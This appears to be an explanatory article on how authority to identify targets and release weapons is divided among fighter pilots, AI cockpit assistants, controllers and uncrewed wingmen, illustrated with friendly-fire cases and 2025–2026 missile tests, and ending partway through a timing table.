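# Who authorises weapons release when a fighter pilot works with an AI assistant and uncrewed wingmen

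## The steps of an air attack and the aircraft that share them

Crewed-uncrewed teaming means operating crewed and uncrewed aircraft as one team. A fighter pilot leads one or more uncrewed wingmen, which carry sensors, jammers or missiles. Air forces also call these wingmen collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). An AI assistant in the fighter's cockpit helps the pilot run the team by merging sensor data, ranking threats and proposing actions, including shots. Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan are working on combat aircraft for such teams, and wingmen have already fired live missiles in Australian and Turkish trials.

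In a single-seat fighter, the pilot can find a target, judge what it is and fire at it, perhaps after asking a controller for permission over the radio. When the pilot works with an AI assistant and uncrewed wingmen, several people and machines in different aircraft can share these tasks. Working out who authorised a shot therefore starts with breaking the attack into its steps.

### From detection to assessment

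Militaries divide an air attack into steps in different ways. The US Air Force teaches six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but eight work better for a team because they separate the points at which permission can pass between its members.

The first step is detection, when a sensor registers a radar echo, a heat source or a radio emission. Tracking then joins successive detections into a path with a position, speed and heading. Identification establishes what the object is, and the rules for an operation normally require a set level of certainty about this, known as positive identification, before an attack. Declaring the object hostile is a separate step. An aircraft identified with certainty as a Sukhoi fighter may still not be an enemy, since many countries fly Sukhois and most of them are not at war.

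Then someone decides whether to engage. A commander may leave a hostile aircraft alone because it is already turning for home, because missiles are in short supply, or because the rules of engagement (the orders that say when, where and against whom a force may use weapons) forbid a shot across a border. If the decision is to engage, the next step is release, when the weapon leaves the aircraft. Guidance then steers it to the target. A long-range air-to-air missile typically relies on updates from an aircraft for the first part of its flight and on its own seeker, the sensor in its nose, for the last part. The final step is assessment, which determines whether the missile hit and whether the target needs another.

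Before release, a person can reverse any step in this sequence and lose only time, but after release they can intervene only as far as the missile and its data link allow.

### One attack, several holders

In a hypothetical case, an unknown aircraft is flying towards a defended border, 100 km from a Eurofighter with one pilot and an AI assistant. Two uncrewed wingmen fly with the Eurofighter. Wingman A is well out in front and has a radar, and wingman B carries missiles. A crewed radar aircraft circles far behind them, with a controller on board who monitors air traffic across the whole region.

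| Step | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|
| Detect | Wingman A's radar |
| Track | The AI assistant, from the data of wingman A and the radar aircraft |
| Identify | The AI assistant proposes an aircraft type; the controller checks it against flight plans and other sensors |
| Declare hostile | The controller |
| Decide to engage | The controller |
| Release | The pilot approves; wingman B's computer launches the missile |
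| Guide | Wingman A's radar supplies updates, then the missile's seeker takes over |
| Assess | The AI assistant proposes a result; the pilot accepts it or orders another shot |

The controller here holds engagement authority, the power to decide that a particular target may be attacked. The pilot holds weapons-release authority, the power to let a weapon leave an aircraft. As long as different people hold these two powers, either person can stop the attack. Even with the controller's permission, the pilot may refuse to release because a friendly aircraft has crossed the line of fire or because wingman B is out of range. If the controller has not given permission, the pilot may not release, even with a perfect shot.

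That is a real safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks because the controller and the pilot in the example both rely on a track that the same software assembled, partly from the same radar. If the software has confused two aircraft, both people may approve the same mistake in good faith, so the second approval adds little protection.

Wingman B's computer carries out the launch but has no authority over it. In a modern crewed fighter, a computer also carries out the launch after the pilot presses a button. Software that gave the approval as well would be new, and national policies on autonomous weapons differ over such software.

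The hardware does not determine the allocation in the table either. With the same aircraft, the pilot could hold both authorities, for instance when jamming cuts the link to the controller. Someone on the ground could also hold release authority. BAE Systems' Brontanax, a British wingman prototype, can take orders from a fighter pilot or from a mission commander on the ground, according to TWZ's *Brontanax fighter drone is the UK's big leap into collaborative combat aircraft*. But whoever controls an aircraft does not necessarily have authority over its weapons, so this does not establish who may fire from Brontanax.

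### In the loop and on the loop

A machine with a human "in the loop" fires only after a human approves, whereas one with a human "on the loop" may fire unless a human stops it. If wingman B gets no response because the pilot in the example is distracted or the link drops, an in-the-loop system holds its missile and an on-the-loop system launches it.

Supervision on the loop therefore depends on time. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, the gap closes at 500 metres per second. They would close the 100 km in the example in 200 seconds, and all the steps up to release have to fit into rather less than that. During a ten-second pause in which the pilot could veto a launch, they would get five kilometres closer. This time pressure is the military argument for moving humans from in the loop to on it, but it also weakens their supervision, because a veto that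 has to be used within a few seconds, based on a display, may not be much of a decision.

A team can have its human in the loop for one step and on the loop for the next, so neither phrase describes a whole aircraft. Manufacturers do divide tasks this way. Airbus (2026) describes a flight at the ILA Berlin air show in which its MARS (Multiplatform Autonomous Reconfigurable and Secure) software ran two Primoco One 150 drones as one team through two surveillance missions. Thomas Schmitt, who manages the product, explained that the software handles non-critical operations by itself while an operator watches and can step in. For critical decisions, it only makes proposals, and the operator has to give the final authorisation. The human is therefore on the loop for non-critical operations and in the loop for critical decisions.

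The rule's scope then depends on which decisions count as "critical", and Airbus does not list them. Weapons release surely counts. Identification is less certain, because Airbus lists automatic target recognition among the suite's functions. The drones at Berlin carried out surveillance, so the flight tested the early steps of the chain but not the rule about final authorisation in an attack.

In Schmitt's example of an order, an operator tells the team to find all surface-to-air missile systems in a defined area and send back their coordinates and a video. The operator sets the class of target and the boundary, and the software does the searching. An order to destroy the systems could become pre-delegated approval, in which a human approves a class of targets within limits of place, time and number and the machine picks targets within those limits. The alternative is per-target approval,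 in which a human approves each target before a weapon is released at it. Airbus expects to add engagement to the roles its software can take on. An operator could give "final authorisation" under either arrangement, once for the whole area or once for each launcher, so a buyer cannot tell from the phrase alone which one Airbus means.

In October Airbus and the American company Kratos reported a flight of the U740 Valkyrie, a wingman with an internal weapons bay that is to carry MARS. Airforce Technology's *Airbus and Kratos complete first European flight of U740 Valkyrie* paraphrases the companies as saying that the control structure would retain human involvement in critical decisions. This is even looser than the earlier formula, because it covers a person who can veto a launch and, arguably, one who wrote the target list the day before. The looseness may only be the result of a journalist's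 shortening, but a government that wants a human to approve each shot beforehand would need to put stricter wording into the contract.

The law of armed conflict attaches duties to these decisions, however a force divides them up. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three that apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack oblige "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from a disproportionate attack. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or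 that the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts all three duties as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States and Türkiye. The treaty is usually read as placing these duties on people, so a commander who hands a step to software keeps the duty that goes with it. In the example, the duty to verify falls most plainly on the controller, but also on the pilot, who can still refuse.

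### The programmes at the end of 2026

None of the European and Japanese programmes that would field such teams has reached service, and several of them changed shape during 2026.

France and Germany dropped the joint fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in June, after months of dispute over control and specifications (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). President Emmanuel Macron confirmed in July that work would continue on the combat cloud, the network meant to share sensor data, target tracks and commands among aircraft, ships and ground stations (UA.News, *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*). France is now developing its own fighter, so French and German pilots may eventually send approvals over a shared network from different types of aircraft.

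Germany has yet to choose a replacement. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027 on whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese programme or pursue an Airbus-led project with other European partners that would deliver in the early 2040s (AviationPros, 2026). Italy has offered Germany observer status in the three-country programme as a step towards membership (UA.News, *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*). On 30 November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, agreed that their defence ministers would take the matter up with industry (Yeni Şafak, *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program*, 2026).

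That programme, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), is further along. On 3 July its managing agency awarded a £4.6 billion contract to Edgewing, the three countries' joint company. The contract runs for 18 months and completes the concept and assessment phase, according to Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026). The aircraft is due to enter service in 2035, and the present stage is still to establish its key requirements, according to the UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract*. The partners therefore seem to have time to settle how a GCAP pilot and the wingmen will divide an attack.

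Britain is also starting its own wingman programme, which Pollard (2026) named Storm Fighter in his keynote speech at the Global Air and Space Chiefs' Conference. The government has set aside £300 million to begin it. The minister said the future aircraft would both protect the crewed jets and attack for them.

BAE Systems showed its Brontanax prototype at the Farnborough air show the same month. The aircraft is about the size of a Hawk training jet, and BAE paid for it itself. Its intended roles include electronic warfare and strikes on air and ground targets, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax*. The Royal Air Force plans to fly it in 2027 to inform Storm Fighter, according to Jennings (2026) in *Farnborough 2026*, but the government's investment plan, cited in Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"*, gave "at least 2030" for a demonstrator.

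In October, Airbus and Kratos announced the Valkyrie's first European flight, which included a rocket-assisted take-off, speeds of up to Mach 0.8 and mid-air changes to the mission, according to Airforce Technology. The companies mentioned no weapon. They want to deliver a combat-ready version to the German Air Force by 2029. Airbus plans to follow it in the early 2030s with a larger design, the U760 Ravenstorm, armed with medium- and long-range air-to-air missiles, according to its preview of the Berlin show (Airbus, 2026).

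It is still unclear whether Germany will buy either. In October it dropped a plan to buy Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat quickly. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the remaining, broader competition to run into the next decade, past Airbus's delivery date.

Both the Valkyrie and Brontanax are meant to fly with the Eurofighter, which the British call the Typhoon. If either keeps to its schedule, the first European pilots to lead an armed wingman will probably do so from a Eurofighter, years before a GCAP fighter enters service. The Eurofighter's makers have sped up work to add crewed-uncrewed teaming over the past year, Janes (2026) reports, and a BAE test pilot, Andrew Mallery-Blythe, has demonstrated some early concepts in a simulator with one large display instead of the three in today's aircraft.

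## How a target is identified and declared hostile

In the example of the unknown aircraft 100 km from a Eurofighter, the AI assistant proposed an aircraft type and the controller declared the aircraft hostile. If they misidentify the aircraft, the pilot can do everything else correctly and still kill an allied crew.

### The evidence

The usual first check is identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar or an aircraft transmits a coded challenge, and a transponder in the aircraft being checked replies with a code. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that some modes are open, others are encrypted, and several can run in parallel. IFF can only identify friendly aircraft. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral or an ally with a broken transponder.

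Radar can also help identify the type of aircraft. Spinning engine blades leave a pattern in the echo, and a high-resolution radar can measure how the echo is spread along the airframe. Both methods depend on the angle of view, and neither identifies the aircraft's nationality.

Emissions are another clue, since a receiver can compare a radar's frequency and pulse pattern with a library of known radars. But they can also mislead. In March 2003, an American F-16 pilot over Iraq fired at the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. He had received a warning that the radar had targeted him and assumed it was Iraqi.

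Flight behaviour (speed, height, heading and rate of descent) can be measured for almost any track, but it is ambiguous. A jet coming in to land can resemble a diving missile, and misread flight paths have contributed to airliners being shot down. Airspace plans help to identify friendly aircraft by reserving routes, heights and times for them, provided that every crew able to fire a missile has the plan.

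Visual identification requires someone to get close, and it can still fail because people tend to see what they expect to see. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The attack killed 26 people, according to a review of the investigations by the US congressional auditor, GAO (1997).

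### From evidence to a declaration

Fusion software must identify which measurements come from the same aircraft and join them into one track. If it attaches a friendly IFF reply to the wrong track, the wrong aircraft gains protection from attack and the aircraft that sent the reply loses it. The software then gives the track a proposed identity and, in some designs, a confidence value.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate such a value. It starts with the odds that any aircraft in that airspace is hostile and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

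odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Each ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence from a hostile aircraft divided by the probability of seeing it from any other aircraft. Multiplying the ratios only works if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. If two radars run the same recognition software on the same odd echo, multiplying their ratios may count one mistake twice.

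Rules often require two independent kinds of evidence before an aircraft is declared hostile. One typically suggests the aircraft is not friendly, such as a missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply on a route with no friendly flights. The other suggests it is an enemy, such as the radar signature of an enemy type or a take-off from an enemy airfield. Both are unlikely to be wrong at once because, for example, a broken transponder does not change the radar echo from an engine. Forces normally keep the exact criteria secret because an enemy who knew them could imitate a friendly aircraft.

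The commander of an operation decides who may apply these criteria and declare a track hostile. A ground centre usually has the widest picture, including flight plans and data from many radars. An airborne controller has much of the same information and can detect low-flying aircraft that hills hide from ground radar. The pilot may have the sensor closest to the target but knows less about the rest of the airspace. A commander may therefore let pilots declare a track hostile only when data from their own sensors meets the criteria, or only when they lose contact with the controller. Self-defence rules can let a unit that believes it is under attack identify the threat and fire on its own authority.

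### How often a flagged aircraft is not hostile

Suppose 10 of 100 tracked aircraft are hostile, and a classifier flags 95% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile aircraft and 1.8 others. About one in six flagged aircraft (1.8 of 11.3, or 16%) is therefore not hostile, even though the classifier clears 98% of the non-hostile aircraft.

The result depends heavily on how many hostile aircraft there are. The table applies the same classifier to 10,000 tracks.

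| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks flagged | Other tracks flagged | Share of flagged tracks that are not hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 95% |

Adding a second, fully independent check with the same error rates, and requiring both checks to flag a track, would cut the 16% to 0.4%. But the pair would catch only 90% of hostile aircraft instead of 95%, so they would miss twice as many. No setting removes both errors, and a Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon concluded in 1995 that forces can reduce friendly fire to a practical minimum but never entirely prevent it.

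### When the pilot sees only a symbol

When a pilot challenges an aircraft, gets no reply and flies closer to look, the pilot knows what each check showed. With an AI assistant, the pilot may see only a red symbol and a percentage.

That percentage depends on an assumption about how common hostile aircraft are. If the developers tested the classifier in the example on data in which half the tracks were hostile, its flags were right 98% of the time. In airspace where 1% of tracks are hostile, its flags are right only 32% of the time. The display may still show 98% unless someone has estimated the share of hostile tracks in that airspace and entered it into the software.

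A sensor fault can do as much damage. If every non-hostile aircraft is a friend, friends reply to 98% of IFF challenges and enemies never reply, then silence is 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, and it raises the 32% to 96%. But if the IFF receiver is broken, no reply can arrive from anyone, so silence is not evidence either way and the correct figure is still 32%. Software that does not register the fault will display 96%, and a pilot who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the receiver is working.

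A classification is harder for the pilot to check when it comes from a wingman far ahead, because the pilot may be out of visual range and may have switched off the fighter's own radar to avoid detection. If there is time, a wingman can help with the check by flying close enough to photograph the target without risking a crew. An assistant could list the evidence behind a symbol on the pilot's display, with the age of each item and the state of the sensor. Whether the pilot's approval adds anything depends a good deal on these design choices.

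### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had seen a symbol that wrongly indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired.

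According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a loss of power, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The classification criteria in the Patriot's computer were also very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the known Iraqi threat. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The software already used a missing IFF reply as one criterion, so the Patriot crew's own IFF challenge probably added little new evidence, although it must have felt like a second check.

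The crew could not have known that the transponder had failed, and they knew less than they could have about the traffic around them because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. A human decided to fire and followed the rules, which were too weak to prevent the error.

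Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the classification went through a command centre before the launch. Two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered one of them to prepare to launch, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The military's public summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet, so it remains unclear which input failed. The staff in the centre may have taken the two reports as confirmation, but if both batteries applied similar software to the same aircraft, the second report was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

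In its review of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005) criticised the encrypted IFF mode, poor data sharing between air-defence systems and largely automatic operation. It also gave figures that fit the Bayes example well. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio of friends to enemies that the board put at 4,000 to 1. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, far lower than the classifier's 2%. Even so, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two in eleven. The share was this high despite the low error rate because there were so few enemy targets.

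Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane. This advice is sound only if the crew knows the target is an aeroplane, and in both cases the system had labelled the aeroplane a missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design.

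### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time, as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

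Identification failed mainly on the ship. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks. Some of the faults were in fusion. The investigators' list, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, includes out-of-date IFF data and replies that the system did not match with the tracks it shared with other units. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the IFF fault. The crew labelled the jets "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They therefore treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the jets when, as in the example of the broken receiver, it was not.

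The captain could have known much more than the Patriot crew. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found people across the carrier's strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. The investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". In mitigation, the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. But the strike group's legal adviser saw friendly tracks where the Gettysburg had reported a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

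The strike group already had a network for sharing tracks, and faults in it helped to cause the mistake. A shared picture of the kind Europe's combat cloud is meant to provide might have prevented the mistake, but it could have similar faults. A Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting the ships' combat system.

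### Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026. US Central Command said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). In May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed friendly fire as the cause. All six crew members survived.

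The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the loss of three US F-15s on a Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles, but Reuters could not verify this, according to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited unnamed people who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that a pilot on air defence should first send an IFF challenge and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. He added that even if the F-15s' transponders were off, that would not justify an attack without some sign of hostile intent.

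It is not publicly known which of these checks failed or whether the transponders were on. The former pilot inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles came from behind and were probably heat-seeking. If he is right, the Kuwaiti pilot may well have been close enough to recognise the jets in daylight.

The Kuwaitis had reason to expect an attack. The day before, an Iranian drone that American radar never detected had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A pilot who expects most tracks to be hostile will accept weaker evidence that any one of them is. But a fighter was probably more likely to be friendly than hostile, since about 200 fighters had taken part in the American operation by 3 March.

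There is no public evidence that AI classified the jets shot down by friendly fire in Kuwait, although New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the shootdown as a warning about AI. It is also unclear whether a ground controller declared the jets hostile or the pilot did so alone.

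## Approval of each target by a human

With per-target approval, the pilot in the Eurofighter example decides on each shot after a controller has declared the approaching aircraft hostile and permitted an attack. The AI assistant might calculate that wingman B, which carries the missiles, has the best shot, and propose that it fire. The display shows the pilot the track, the evidence for its identity, the age of the data, the aircraft that would fire and any friendly aircraft near the line of fire. The pilot approves, refuses or waits. An approval travels over the data link to wingman B, whose computer checks that it holds the same track and that the target is in range, and then launches the missile. If the pilot does nothing, wingman B does not fire.

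US Air Force generals described something similar in late 2022, when the service was still deciding how pilots would command wingmen. According to DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined an airman telling the drone "live, live, die" to spare two potential targets and have it destroy a third. Major General Scott Jobe told reporters to think of the wingman as "an extension of your weapons bay". The pilot would pick a track, probably by pressing a button or marking it on a screen, and the wingman would engage it.

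The comparison is imperfect because a pilot can fire from the fighter's own weapons bay almost immediately after deciding to, while a wingman may have to fly for a minute to get into position. If the pilot approves the launch before this manoeuvre, the approval can be out of date by the time the wingman fires, because the target has turned for home or a friendly aircraft has entered the area. If the wingman requests approval once it is in position, the approval is current, but the pilot may have to attend to the same target twice. "Live, live, die" could describe either arrangement, and both count as per-target approval. A government that wants a human to judge the situation at launch therefore needs to specify when the pilot must give approval or how soon it expires.

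Jobe also said there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future". "On the loop" usually means that the wingman could fire unless someone stopped it. He was probably using the phrase loosely, since he ruled out a drone that starts shooting on its own, and Kunkel said a person would consent to any lethal release.

### Who approved the shots in flight tests

Four designs of uncrewed wingman have fired air-to-air missiles in publicly announced tests since November 2025. In Sweden, an AI agent has also flown a Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire, although the published accounts don't mention a launch.

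| Test | Target | Who or what tracked it | Who approved the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E, Sweden, May and June 2025 | A second Gripen, no launch reported | The fighter's own sensors | The pilot, on a cue from the AI |
| Kızılelma, Türkiye, late November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone, hit | The wingman's own radar | Not disclosed |
| MQ-28, Australia, 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone, hit | An F/A-18F fighter | An operator in an E-7A radar aircraft |
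| YFQ-44A, United States, July 2026 | Digital target | The software received a track from an undisclosed source | An operator, reportedly on the ground |
| YFQ-42A, United States, November 2026 | Digital target | Not disclosed | Not described |

The Australian test has the clearest division of labour. Boeing (2025) reports that the three aircraft took off from separate places, and that an operator on the E-7A then took custody of the MQ-28 and oversaw safety and the engagement. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. It destroyed an Australian-made Phoenix target drone, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

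This resembles the Eurofighter example, except that the operator on the E-7A radar aircraft seems to have held both engagement authority and weapons-release authority. The fighter's crew supplied the evidence. The operator could in principle have compared the fighter's track with the E-7A's own radar, which would have made the approval a fairly independent check, but Boeing does not mention this. Moon's *Ghost Bat hits target in live fire*, the Australian air force's account, mentions the E-7A but neither the authorisation nor the fighter's part in the test, so Boeing is the only source here for how authority was divided.

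The Turkish wingman, the Kızılelma, did more of the work itself. In a rehearsal on 20 November, it tracked a crewed F-16 and simulated a missile shot at it, according to Army Recognition's *F-16 fighter jet outmatched by Türkiye's Kizilelma drone* (2025). In the live test off Sinop, on the Black Sea, it detected and tracked the target with its own radar, then fired a Turkish Gökdoğan missile, according to Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing*. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* dates this shot to 29 November, while other reports give the 28th or the 30th.

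It is not publicly known who approved the shot. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the aircraft fired without permission, because the manufacturer, Baykar, and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. The article suggests that a crew member in one of the accompanying F-16s gave the approval. It is plausible that someone gave permission, but an operator on the ground would fit the known facts just as well as an F-16 crew member.

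Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes the manufacturer Anduril's account of the launch. According to Anduril, its software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the human was on the ground and that the aircraft did most of the work of locating the target. The claim about locating the target goes further than Anduril's account, in which the software received the track.

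The missile was an inert AIM-120, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The target existed only as data, so the test could not show whether anyone would have noticed a wrong identification. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target, so that test has the same limitation. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) describes the missile's launch from an internal weapons bay as the main novelty of that shot.

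None of these accounts describes a fighter pilot approving a wingman's live shot from the cockpit, although Jobe had this in mind and Europe's manufacturers promise it. In the wingman concept that Airbus (2024) presented in Berlin, the pilots of crewed jets such as the Eurofighter give the orders and "always have the decision-making authority".

American crews have tested parts of this arrangement. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot commanded an uncrewed MQ-20 from the cockpit on a mock mission, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A year later, an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two autonomous XQ-58 drones in a two-against-two scenario, mainly to test pilot workload. Major Trent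 McMullen told a conference that his team requires AI agents to ask permission before taking simulated shots (Aerospace America, 2026).

In the Swedish flights, the AI flew the aircraft and the human pilot kept the decision to fire. Helsing (2025), which developed the AI agent Centaur, reports that Centaur flew a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June. It manoeuvred against a second, human-controlled Gripen beyond visual range and gave "fire commands" to the pilot, while a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* describes a third flight, in which the testers varied the starting distances and speeds and sometimes withheld command-and-control data. The article says that Centaur "cued" the pilot, which is more accurate than "fire commands" if the pilot could refuse.

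Helsing estimates that the agent in the third flight gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience in a few hours of training. If Centaur times a shot better than the pilot does, the pilot has good reason to follow its cue. But the flights involved a known opponent, so they did not test whether the AI or the pilot would have recognised an aircraft that should not be attacked. A pilot who follows the cue on when to fire still has to decide whether the aircraft should be attacked.

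### What the makers call autonomous

Boeing called the MQ-28 test an "autonomous weapon engagement" but said in the same press release that the E-7A authorised it. Baykar said the Kızılelma had used its missile "independently", according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025). SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that the president of General Atomics' aircraft business said the MQ-20's software could "make independent decisions" and execute the pilot's commands in a second F-22 test.

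These claims are compatible with human approval if "autonomous" refers to flying, getting into position and running the launch sequence. By Boeing's own account, the MQ-28 did not identify its target or decide to attack it. The Kızılelma was arguably more autonomous in sensing, since it used its own radar, but that does not show who authorised the shot, because an aircraft can find a target unaided and still need permission to fire.

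The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the YFQ-44A shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that wingmen could carry out the sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This phrase might describe the launch conditions for one approved target, but it could also cover advance approval of several.

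American policy does not clearly rule out the looser reading. At the conference where McMullen spoke, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. He said operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release. The directive's wording is weaker. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require approval of every shot. Per-target approval for American wingmen therefore looks like programme policy, which the Air Force could relax if senior officials agreed.

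When Airbus presented its wingman concept, Helsing's co-chief executive, Gundbert Scherf, promised that there would "always" be a human in the loop but expected the most dangerous parts of a mission to need a high degree of autonomy. An enemy is also most likely to jam the link to the pilot in those parts. To keep that promise, the wingman must not fire if the link fails.

### How much time the human has

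The main military objection to per-target approval is that air combat leaves too little time for it. A simple budget shows how much time there is:

spare time = (detection range − latest firing range) ÷ closing speed − (link + display + decision + release delays)

Both ranges are distances from the wingman that carries the missile. The latest firing range is the distance by which the wingman has to shoot, for instance because the enemy could otherwise fire first. If the spare time is negative, the approval comes too late.

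Suppose a sensor detects the target at 100 km, the wingman must fire by 60 km, and the wingman and target close at 600 metres per second. They close those 40 km in about 67 seconds. If the data link takes 4 seconds for the round trip, the assistant needs 10 seconds to build a track and display a proposal, and the release takes 5 seconds, 48 seconds remain for human decisions. A pilot who needs 15 seconds for each target could approve three, one after another. All these figures are illustrative, and the delays are assumptions rather than measurements.

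| Case | Time before the latest shot | Time left for decisions | Targets at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 67 s | 48 s | 3 |
| Detection at 80 km | 33 s | 14 s | 0 |
| Closing speed of 900 m/s | 44 s | 25 s | 1 |
| Detection at 130 km | 117 s | 98 s | 6 |

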